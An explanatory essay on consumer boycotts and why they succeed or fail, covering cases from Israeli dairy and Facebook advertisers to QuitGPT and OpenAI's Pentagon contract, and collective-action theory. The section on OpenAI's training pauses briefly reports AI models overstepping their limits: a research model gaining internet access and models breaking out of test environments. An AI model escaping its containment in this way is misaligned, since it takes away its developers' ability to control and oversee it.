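Israeli consumers boycotted cottage cheese in 2011 and won a change that lasted for years. *June 29* (Bush, 2015) reports that the price of this staple had risen by more than 45% after the government stopped regulating it, and that over 100,000 people joined a protest Itzik Alrov had started on Facebook. Tnuva, which controlled 70% of the country's dairy market, cut its price within the month.

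Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017), in *Consumers' activism*, estimated that demand at the start of the boycott would have been 30% higher without it, so consumers were buying about 23% less than they otherwise would have. Prices were still low six years later, partly because shoppers had become more willing to switch brands when prices differed. But prices were also well below the level that this greater sensitivity would predict, and the authors suggest that producers kept them low because they feared another public backlash.

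Shoppers could check whether the producers were complying by looking at shelf prices, but price boycotts don't reliably produce lasting results. *American consumer boycotts*, a historical review of American food-price protests from the early 1900s to the 1970s, found that they affected shop prices only temporarily.

### The advertisers who left Facebook

In June 2020 the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP, Color of Change and other civil rights groups launched Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign that asked businesses to stop advertising on Facebook for July. The groups wanted the company to do more about hate speech and misinformation. More than 1,000 advertisers took part, including Verizon. Facebook's shares fell by about 8% on 26 June, when Unilever announced that it would stop advertising there, but recovered within two weeks.

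The boycott had little visible effect on Facebook's revenue. The company told investors that its advertising sales in the first three weeks of July had grown at about the same rate as in the previous quarter, roughly 10%. From July to September its total revenue was $21.5 billion, 22% more than a year earlier. Facebook had over 9 million advertisers, and the largest 100 supplied only 16% of its revenue. If all 100 had stopped buying for the whole of July, it would have lost at most about a sixth of that month's revenue. It would probably have lost less, because it auctions advertising space, and when a large brand stops bidding, another advertiser can take the space at a somewhat lower price.

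Facebook still changed some of its policies. On the day its shares fell, it said it would label rule-breaking posts that it left up as newsworthy, and would ban advertisements describing people of a particular ethnicity or immigration status as a threat. It also agreed to create a senior civil rights position. In September it accepted common definitions of harmful content that it had negotiated with advertisers, and in October it banned Holocaust denial. The organisers had made ten demands. After meeting Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, in July, they complained that he had addressed only the demand for a civil rights position, and only in part.

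The boycott probably sped up some of these changes, but Facebook was under other pressure too. An outside audit of its civil rights record had begun in 2018 and ended that July, a presidential election was approaching, and some of its staff had protested in June over its handling of Trump's posts. The company, by then called Meta, reversed some of the gains in January 2025, when it loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced an end to its fact-checking programme in the United States. By then its advertisers also had a new reason to be cautious about boycotting, because X, formerly Twitter, had sued companies over a later advertising boycott.

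### Why the success rates may be wrong

Newspapers report only a small share of boycotts. The six largest American papers mentioned 213 between 1990 and 2007, about 12 a year, according to UT Austin's *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017). Yet Chavis and Leslie cite an estimate that about 40% of the 50 largest American companies may face a boycott at any time. If the missing boycotts mostly failed, the published success rates are too high. Suppose organisers call 400 boycotts and newspapers report 100 of them. If 25 of the reported boycotts and 15 of the others succeed, a researcher who relies on newspapers will find a success rate of 25%, when the true rate is 10%. King (2011) acknowledges that newspapers miss some boycotts, but argues that those without coverage are of less interest because they have little chance of disrupting a company.

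Some reported boycotts never took place. Garrett (1987), in *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts*, found 38 boycotts reported in the press from 1981 to 1984 and tried to trace the people involved. In three cases, both the organisers and the target's managers said there had been no boycott.

Garrett's interviews also suggest that boycott success rates can err in the opposite direction, by understating how often campaigns work. Organisers often said that they had turned to a boycott only because managers wouldn't listen to their complaints. When a company gives in earlier, as Lowe's did to the Rainforest Action Network, there is no boycott to count. Suppose campaigners threaten to boycott 100 companies and 40 concede at once. If the campaigners boycott the other 60 and 15 of those concede, the boycotts succeed 25% of the time, but the campaign has won concessions from 55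 of the 100 companies.

Counts of concessions also don't show what the companies would have done without a boycott. Researchers could estimate this by comparing boycotted companies with similar companies that weren't boycotted, but Friedman and King counted only boycott targets. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how often concessions follow publicised boycotts than of how often the boycotts cause them.

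### When boycotts tend to work

Researchers agree most clearly that boycotts work better when customers have a good substitute. Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad concluded from their economic research that boycotts should be more effective in competitive industries with similar products, while regulators may have to step in where there is less competition, according to LSE (2018). The Goya boycott failed overall but fits this pattern. Liaukonyte told MPR News that it had more effect on beans, which other brands also sell, than on the company's adobo seasoning. But Tnuva retreated in Israel even though it had a 70% market share.

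The boycotters also need to be customers whose loss would hurt the company. Delacote (2011), in *Reasons for the (in)effectiveness of consumer boycotts*, gives the example of tropical timber. The campaigners' supporters live mainly in rich countries, but only about 20% of the timber is exported, so most of the buyers are out of their reach. Delacote adds that supporters must be able to tell which products to avoid. Lists of cosmetics companies that test on animals can run to hundreds of names, and few people will consult one while shopping.

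Media attention makes concessions more likely, but its effect on sales is less certain. Chavis and Leslie found that front-page stories about the wine boycott had no more effect than other stories, and that support from Bill O'Reilly, a popular television host, made no difference. These results are compatible with King's, since bad publicity can embarrass a company even if its customers keep buying. Public attention may be getting scarcer. King told Northwestern University that boycotts are now so common that companies might do better to wait for the controversy to pass.

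Whether a company should wait out a boycott depends on how much the demand would cost and how long the boycotters can last. Delacote treats a boycott as a war of attrition, in which each side loses something for every period it holds out and the side that lasts longer wins. If a company would lose $10 million a month from a boycott and complying would cost $60 million, it gains by conceding only if it expects the boycott to continue for more than six months. Chavis and Leslie estimate that the wine boycott had almost faded after six months. The boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula lasted about seven years, but few campaigns can keep going that long. At the same monthly loss, a $5 million demand would be worth meeting if the company expected the boycott to continue for more than about two weeks.

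## What have boycotts of AI companies achieved?

Boycotts over AI have helped win promises about weapons and surveillance. In 2018, researchers boycotted a South Korean university and within days got the assurance they wanted. In March 2026, OpenAI tightened a military contract while users were deleting ChatGPT, though its staff and outside critics were also pressing it. Neither campaign asked developers to change how they test or contain their models, which is what most safety rules now in force are about.

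### The researchers who refused to work with KAIST

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST about its plans. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell recalled in Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that after two weeks Walsh proposed a boycott and began collecting signatures.

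The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh and colleagues, 2018) had 56 signers from 30 countries, including Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They promised not to visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

They had planned to release the letter on 4 April. KAIST denied that it intended to build such weapons, and Shin publicly promised that it would not. Walsh said at first that the response left "some questions unanswered", according to CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’*. But Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported that by 9 April the signers had accepted Shin's guarantees and called off the boycott.

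These researchers withheld collaboration rather than purchases. KAIST could not easily replace them, because the signers included some of the best-known people in the field. The demand was also easy to meet. If KAIST had never meant to build the weapons, it gave up almost nothing by promising not to, and the boycott may have changed the university's public statements more than its conduct. The letter asked only for an assurance, so the signers had no agreed way to check the centre's work afterwards.

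### How QuitGPT began

The largest boycott of an AI company started over political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. Together they supplied almost a quarter of what it raised in the second half of 2025. In late January 2026 a few dozen left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties launched the boycott, called QuitGPT, in response, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. The activists also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened job applicants' CVs with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

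An early version of QuitGPT's website gave only one condition for ending the boycott, which was that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political funds. It listed many other complaints, including advertisements in ChatGPT and users' emotional dependence on it. OpenAI had not publicly responded when TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* covered the campaign that February.

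The campaign grew much faster after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic had broken down because Anthropic wanted guarantees against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

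QuitGPT then added to its demands. In an interview for Psst.org's *Raving Against the Machine*, its organisers said OpenAI must also refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They said they would end the boycott only once OpenAI had met all the demands and someone had verified it. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company has less reason to concede if it expects more demands to follow, and QuitGPT's list had grown within weeks.

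In June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock offering, QuitGPT issued a statement comparing the company to a "greedy optimization" algorithm, which pursues short-term gains and ignores long-term consequences. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide, 2026) described the campaign as unlikely to slow AI adoption by itself.

Organisers have also tried to persuade institutions to join the boycott. They say one supporter at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures urging the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. About 4,200 people would have to cancel $20 monthly plans to reduce OpenAI's revenue by the same amount.

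### What the campaign counted

QuitGPT's published total grew from 17,000 to 2.5 million in less than a month, but the two numbers measure different things. The 17,000 people reported by 12 February had signed up on a website that asked whether they had cancelled their subscriptions or would stop using the chatbot. *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide, 2026) said the next figure, 700,000, counted pledges to cancel and had not been independently verified.

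By 2 March the count was 1.5 million, which Farrant (2026) reported covered people who had cancelled, signed up or shared boycott messages on social media. The 2.5 million that KTVU reported later that week covered the same three groups. An early version of QuitGPT's website counted people who "have joined the boycott", while a later version counted people who "have taken action", which included sharing on social media, according to a footnote.

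A total that includes shares can grow quickly. One QuitGPT post on Instagram had more than 36 million views and 1.3 million likes by mid-February. Someone who shared a post but kept a paid subscription would have counted as taking action, and someone who signed on the website and also shared a post might have been counted twice.

By June the total was four million, based on signatures, share counts and what the campaign called credible app usage data. In the Psst.org interview, the organisers gave a total of 4.5 million but estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 subscription cancellations, or about one for every 22 people they counted.

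### What ChatGPT's users did

According to data from the app data firm Sensor Tower, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). The organisers' figure of almost 600% is about twice as high. Over the four days to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were three times the previous month's level, which adds up to about eight ordinary days' worth of extra uninstalls.

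American downloads of the app also fell, by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Daily ChatGPT users in the United States dropped by 13% on Saturday too, but their number was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so some of that drop may have been the normal weekend lull. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday.

Many of the people who left seem to have gone to Claude. On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday. QuitGPT had become partly a buycott, in which customers rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

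A small loss of users for OpenAI could be a large gain for Anthropic. Lee reports that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, its audience would have grown by 60%. Gaining users by taking a popular stand may therefore have influenced developers more than losing them by taking an unpopular one, at least when the developer gaining users was small.

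The boycott doesn't account for all of Claude's rise. Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store on 28 February, but it had already climbed about 100 places between 28 January and 22 February. Anthropic had also just released a feature that let people import their saved memory from another chatbot, which made switching easier.

ChatGPT had been losing market share for more than a year before the boycott. Alberto reports that its share of the American mobile chatbot market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. Google's Gemini gained share over the same period, and Elon Musk's Grok rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. QuitGPT asks people not to use Grok, so much of this shift was unrelated to the campaign's concerns. Any estimate of the boycott's effect on ChatGPT's market share has to account for this earlier decline.

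OpenAI's annualised revenue kept growing through the QuitGPT boycott, from a little over $20 billion in late 2025 to $50 billion by the end of November 2026. It might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to show in the total.

### The most it could have cost OpenAI

Suppose that all 2.5 million people in the March count had been paying $20 a month, and that all of them cancelled and stayed away for a year. OpenAI would have lost

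2,500,000 × $20 × 12 = $600 million

That is 2% of the roughly $30 billion the company aimed to earn in 2026. A few people on more expensive plans would push the figure up slightly, but the true loss must have been far smaller, because the count included people who had only shared a post or had never paid.

According to Alberto, only about 4% of ChatGPT's weekly users were individual subscribers. If the same share of the people in QuitGPT's count were subscribers, losing all 100,000 or so of them would have cost OpenAI $24 million a year. The real share was probably higher, since the campaign targeted people with subscriptions to cancel. The organisers estimated 200,000 cancellations, which would have cost OpenAI $48 million a year, or 0.16% of the revenue target.

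Some of those subscribers would have left anyway. Attack of the Fanboy describes Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer in Singapore who cancelled his $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription after learning of Brockman's donation. He was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding and its rambling answers, and he called the donation "the straw that broke the camel's back".

The organisers also say the cancellations cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so this claim can't be checked against a share price. The organisers presumably reached the figure by multiplying the lost revenue by about 31, which assumes that the subscribers never come back.

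Military work was worth more to OpenAI than those subscribers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that the company said its earlier Pentagon contract, won in June 2025, was worth up to $200 million over a year. More than 800,000 people would have to cancel $20-a-month plans for a year for OpenAI to lose that much revenue.

### What changed in the Pentagon contract

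OpenAI published parts of its new agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February and amended them on 2 March. The original terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The amendment banned intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

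The reference to bought data closed a gap in the first version. Data brokers sell records of where people's phones have been. The Pentagon might have argued that these records aren't private because anyone can buy them, and used the models to work out who had attended a protest. The new wording forbids deliberate tracking of this kind.

But the word "deliberate" leaves room for incidental monitoring. An analyst looking for a foreign suspect could turn up the movements of thousands of Americans, and the Pentagon could say it had not set out to monitor them. The added clauses also did not change the wording on autonomous weapons, although weapons were one of QuitGPT's concerns. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week only raised more questions about how far it would go to please the government.

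Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". QuitGPT's organisers cite this admission as evidence that public pressure works. It shows that the reaction bothered Altman, but not whose reaction influenced him most.

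Some OpenAI employees questioned the deal in public, and almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed a letter, Townhall (2026) reported. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* says that the criticism and the departing users got OpenAI's attention, but that a series of leaks probably explains how far it retreated. The leaks suggested that OpenAI had pursued the deal while Anthropic was still negotiating. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said the first version of the contract left too many questions open about the new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible.

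Staff and outside critics probably had the most influence on the amendment's wording. It answered a specific legal objection about bought data, which OpenAI couldn't have learned from a rise in cancellations, and it came within three days, before the company could have lost much subscription revenue. Customers may have sped up the change, because the wave of uninstalls and one-star reviews made the criticism harder to wait out, but the contract might well have changed without them.

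*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) notes that employee protests ended Google's contracts for Project Maven, which supplied AI to the US military. Protests against Project Nimbus, Google's work for the Israeli government, failed, partly because the contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services. The Pentagon, by contrast, was willing to reopen OpenAI's contract when it was only days old.

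### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI also paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, Axios reported that month. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both pauses affected a central part of a developer's work, which organisers of a boycott over safety would hope to do.

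OpenAI halted work in September in response to a research model gaining limited access to the internet, which explains the pause much more directly than customer pressure does. After the pause, it kept live internet access out of its frontier training. The August pause came a few weeks after the Hugging Face hack, which gave the company good reason to review its training whether or not subscribers were leaving.

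Pressure also came from inside the industry. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that concern grew over the summer as models broke out of their test environments, and rose further in September when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later, Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

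Some paying customers opposed a slowdown. Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the developers that September, arguing that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable and break antitrust law. They accepted that safety might require a pause, but objected to companies arranging one among themselves. Developers that listen to their customers will therefore face pressure to release better models sooner as well as pressure to stop.

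### A boycott of every developer

On 9 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that the leading laboratories were knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan to control the risks. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely, but worries about pathogens designed with AI, wars fuelled by disinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure.

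Marcus would end the boycott if the laboratories "get their house in order". He wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust, and to stop giving it access to the internet, until there are better technical and political answers. On the technical side, he wants systems that follow instructions reliably, which might mean replacing large language models with something more predictable. On the political side, he proposes a deal with China so that an American pause would not hand China the lead.

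A company would struggle to end this boycott by complying. KAIST's president could meet the researchers' demand with one statement, but Marcus doesn't define a reliability test that a model could pass. The political conditions depend on governments. Because the boycott covers every developer of generative AI, if one company improved its safety practices, it still might not win back any customers.

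Following Marcus would also require customers to give up more than QuitGPT does, because they would have to do without generative AI altogether, whereas people who leave ChatGPT can immediately switch to Claude. In July, 150 public figures had called for a similar boycott over copyright, the environment and creative jobs. Clubic's *Boycotter l’IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) questioned how much that boycott could achieve, because businesses account for so much of the technology's use.

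People who wanted a halt also organised protests. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office in August after a two-hour occupation. In September dozens of people marched through San Francisco to demand a pause and a global treaty, and called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit, according to Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă*. The companies may find employees harder to replace than $20-a-month subscriptions.

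Research by Pi and colleagues suggests why a general halt is so hard to win. They studied 43 disputes in which people made specific demands over AI through lawsuits, complaints, protests and boycotts. Four were settled within a year, including the British government's withdrawal of an algorithm that had set students' exam grades in 2020. In all four, people could see the harm and who had caused it, and the institution had a cheap alternative.

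Three other campaigns attracted plenty of attention and failed: one against Project Nimbus, one against facial recognition on São Paulo's metro, and an open-letter campaign for developers to pause their most advanced work. In all three, the harm was mostly in the future, and meeting the demand would have put at risk something the institution cared about a great deal. Most demands for AI safety standards also concern future harm. KAIST's case suggests that such demands can still succeed, since no robot had hurt anyone there either, but KAIST could agree without risking anything so important to it.

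The 43 cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes that showed a variety of tactics, and stopped adding cases when they were learning nothing new. They also found that winning a promise is often only the first stage. In Idaho, people who had lost disability benefits won a court order in 2017 to replace the formula responsible, but the state had still not fully complied when the researchers wrote.

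### Which company deserves the money

Many people who left ChatGPT in March treated Claude as the ethical choice. On 18 November, a number of experts disagreed in a statement that called its developer, Anthropic, "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February 2026, the month it defied the Pentagon, Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Over 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

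Some evidence also supports Anthropic, including its delay in training a powerful model and Amodei's call for independent auditors to examine AI models. Customers who think a lone pause would let less careful rivals catch up may find it reasonable for Anthropic to wait for the rest of the industry before slowing down. Those who chose Claude because they expected Anthropic to stop when its own models became dangerous have more reason to feel misled.

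The two sides are partly judging different things. Anthropic's refusal in February was about what a customer could do with its models, while the November statement was about what the company was building. OpenAI disputes the comparison on customer use, claiming that its Pentagon agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's earlier one. It points out that it runs the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safety filters and staff involved. Most subscribers cannot check how well those safeguards work.

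Investors were less troubled. Hendrix (2026) reported in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq the day after the statement appeared, and that early demand for its shares looked strong while demonstrators outside held signs reading "Freeze AI". QuitGPT had never fully endorsed Anthropic. Its early website suggested that people who really needed a chatbot use an open-source one, and said only that "even Claude or Gemini" were better than ChatGPT.

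## Why is it hard to get enough buyers to refuse together?

A boycotter gives up a product, but if the company yields, everyone benefits, including the people who kept buying. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group will often fail to act even when all its members want the result. Each member bears the full burden of taking part, gets only a share of the benefit, and can rarely change the outcome alone. Someone who benefits from a joint effort without contributing to it is called a free rider.

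Take the developer in the earlier example, which could meet its subscribers' demand by publishing a $5 million safety report. Each subscriber who leaves for six months costs it $60 in margin, so it should publish if it expects to lose at least 83,334 subscribers by refusing. One person's choice decides the matter only if exactly 83,333 others are leaving. A subscriber who considers only their own interests should join when

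p × b > c

where p is the chance that their choice is decisive, b is what success is worth to them, and c is the cost of going without the product. If p is 1 in 100,000, b is $100, and six months with a slightly worse chatbot costs them $30, joining has an expected benefit of a tenth of a cent. They should keep their subscription.

The result is different for someone who also counts what other people gain. If the report is worth $1 to each of 100 million people, the same tiny chance p of being decisive is worth $1,000, far more than the $30 cost. Free riding is therefore less of a problem among people who boycott for the sake of others. But even they need reason to think the boycott could get near its target, because p is almost zero if only a few thousand people are likely to leave.

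### Why some people join anyway

John and Klein (2003), in *The Boycott Puzzle*, distinguish free riding from what they call the small-agent problem. A free rider expects others to do the boycotting, while a small agent thinks the company won't notice one lost customer. Both have little reason to join, yet boycotts happen. One of John and Klein's explanations is that people overestimate how much difference they make.

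In *Why we Boycott*, Klein, Smith and John (2004) studied people's motives during a real boycott. A European food company, which they call by the pseudonym Bremmer, had announced it would close two factories. In a telephone survey of 1,216 adults, 81% disapproved of the closures, but only 16% said they were boycotting the company and another 17% were tempted to.

Free riding was only one of the things that kept people from boycotting. People were more likely to boycott if they thought it could make a difference or would make them feel better about themselves. They were less likely to if they often bought the company's products or agreed with arguments against boycotting. The arguments people agreed with most were that a boycott would put other workers out of a job and lead shoppers to buy foreign products.

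Making the sacrifice smaller would have helped only a little. In the main analysis, 180 of the 1,108 people boycotted. Klein and colleagues estimated that 230, or 21%, would have done so if giving up the products had been as easy for the whole sample, on average, as it was for the third who bought them least. The estimate rises to more than 500 if people had been both angrier and more convinced that boycotts work. These estimates come from correlations, though, and some people may have decided to boycott first and persuaded themselves afterwards that it would work.

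Beliefs about how many others were taking part also mattered. Boycotters guessed that 40% of customers were boycotting, and non-boycotters guessed 23%. Both guesses were well above the 16% who said they were boycotting, and even that figure may have been too high. In the four months after the call to boycott, the market share of the brand made in the closing factories averaged only about 4% below its earlier level. Some of the people who said they were boycotting may have bought little of the brand before.

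### When everyone waits for someone else

A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. The main example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

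Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person breaks a window, but nobody else will act after seeing only one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

Granovetter describes the process with the equation

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F gives the share whose thresholds are at or below that level. The process stops when F(r) = r. In the first crowd that happens at 100%, and in the second it happens at 1%.

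The same could happen with a boycott. If 100 ChatGPT users care about a safety demand and only one cancels, the other 99 may all be waiting for slightly more people to join, so their inaction doesn't show that they are indifferent. Real groups are probably less sensitive to one missing person than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior reduces this sensitivity. In the second crowd, if someone with a threshold of 2 acts a moment early, the chain starts again and everyone joins.

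Thresholds give organisers a reason to publish large totals, as QuitGPT did, since people may join if they believe many others have. But if a large total makes a boycott look certain to succeed, self-interested customers may decide it doesn't need them.

### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates the idea with a town that must build a dike to stop a flood. Some people may stay home because they hope to free ride. Others are willing to help but fear that too few people will come and their work will be wasted. An assurance contract removes that fear because work starts only if enough people have signed.

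The table shows one person's gain or loss under different arrangements. The figures are Tabarrok's, except for the payment of 10, which is added as an illustration.

| Arrangement | Choice | Too few others join | Enough others join |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No contract | Help | −100 | 900 |
| No contract | Stay at home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts if enough people sign | Sign | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts if enough people sign | Don't sign | 0 | 950 |
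| Work starts only if everyone signs | Sign | 0 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs | Don't sign | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone must sign, and signers get 10 if the target is missed | Sign | 10 | 900 |
| Everyone must sign, and signers get 10 if the target is missed | Don't sign | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary assurance contract removes the risk of losing 100, but a free rider still gets 950 instead of 900. Requiring everyone to sign ends the free riding, but then one refusal stops the project, and someone who expects a refusal has no reason to sign. Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract solves this by also paying the signers if the target is missed, which makes signing the better choice whatever the others do.

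No boycott could require every customer to sign, and with a lower target, someone who expects the boycott to succeed can still gain by staying out. But someone who expects it to fail now has a reason to sign, because they would collect the payment if it did, so pessimism no longer causes the campaign to fail.

Experiments support using refund bonuses to raise money. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) reports that the bonuses worked in laboratory tests Tabarrok ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. Payments designed to encourage early contributions nearly doubled the success rate of crowdfunding campaigns, according to an abstract on the page *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*.

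No boycott seems to have promised to pay its signers if it missed its target. Crowdfunding organisers can cover such payments for failed campaigns with money from successful ones, but a boycott raises no money, so a donor would have to provide it. A crowdfunding site can also charge people's cards when the target is met, whereas nobody can enforce a promise to stop using ChatGPT, so people who never meant to quit could sign just for the payment.

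### Conditional boycotts in practice

Organisers have tried ordinary assurance contracts for boycotts. In 2007 Andrew Mason launched The Point, a website where people could pledge to boycott a company once a set number of others had joined. Springwise reported that the site raised $4.8 million from a venture capital firm within about two months. Mason (2010), in *Startup School Transcript*, explained that the target should be the number of customers whose loss would cost the company more than making the change they wanted, which is the earlier comparison of M with C. One campaign asked people to stop eating at KFC once a million had signed, unless the company adopted certain animal welfare recommendations.

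The Point never attracted many users. After about a year, Mason's team began using it to organise group discounts, and that project became Groupon. Mason said that The Point was meant to achieve huge changes and that the team never worked out how to reach the necessary scale. A discount might need only 30 buyers, each of whom saved money straight away. A conditional pledge can reassure people who have heard of a boycott and care about it, but the organisers still have to find those people.

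A joint refusal is easier to organize when it needs only a few people. Parents who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge promise not to give their child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, when most American pupils are about 14. The promise takes effect once 10 families from the same school and year have signed. That is enough to keep a child from being the only one in the class without a phone, and no company has to change anything. A boycott of an AI developer would need many more people, because 10 cancelled subscriptions would make no difference to the company.

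AI campaigners have tried to organise a protest march through conditional pledges. *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* asked people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 signed up. When it was published, 711 people had pledged. Its readers disagreed about the target. One was willing to fly in for a march of 100,000 but not 10,000, while another thought a smaller march would attract people to the next one. The organisers of a conditional boycott would face the same trade-off, because a high target makes a pledge more worthwhile but less likely to take effect.

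Even when a boycott reaches its target, its signers may not keep their word. In 2012 researchers began boycotting the academic publisher Elsevier over its prices and its restrictions on access to research. Over 80% of the nearly 16,000 signers promised not to publish in its journals. In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) checked the publication records of about 1,000 of them in chemistry and psychology four years later. They couldn't identify 21%, and another 19% had published nothing since signing. Of those who had published, 38% had done so with Elsevier.

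Not all of them had knowingly broken their promise. Some were co-authors with little say over where a paper went, and some may not have known that Elsevier owned journals such as *Cell*. Still, outsiders could check who had published with Elsevier because papers carry their authors' names, and they can't do the same with private chatbot subscriptions. Organisers of an AI boycott could ask for proof of cancellation, but a signer could resubscribe the next day. They could also take a deposit and return it after six months, but they would still need a way to check that signers had stayed away, and the deposit would put some people off.

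Conditional pledges can also protect people who would suffer for speaking out alone. The University of Virginia Library (2020) warned that boycotting Elsevier could badly damage a junior academic's career, and described a newer campaign, Free Our Knowledge, whose pledges take effect only when enough researchers have signed. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) analyses a version that keeps every name secret until the pledge reaches a target number of signatures. A firm that fears upsetting its AI supplier might sign such a pledge when it wouldn't sign an open letter. But the signers must trust whoever holds the list, and people could sign in bad faith and withdraw once the names are published. Cashman suggests setting the target higher to allow for this.

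### Giving up AI

If an employer pays for ChatGPT, only the employer can cancel the subscription, and an employee who refuses to use it may fall behind colleagues. Freelancers can choose for themselves, but they may lose income if the alternative is worse.

AI built into other products is even harder to avoid. Someone who cancels ChatGPT may keep using an accounting program that sends their questions to an OpenAI model. They pay the software firm, which pays OpenAI, and they may not know which model the program uses. Films For Action (2026) notes a similar difficulty with boycotting Amazon, because almost everyone who uses the internet will use a website or app that runs on the company's cloud service.

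People on free plans can't withhold payment, but they can withhold their data, which developers may use to train and test models. Vincent (2026) explains in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* that one person's data makes very little difference to a general model trained on material from millions of people. Specialists have more influence. If only ten people in the world can judge a model's answers in a narrow field, a developer may struggle to replace even a few of them.

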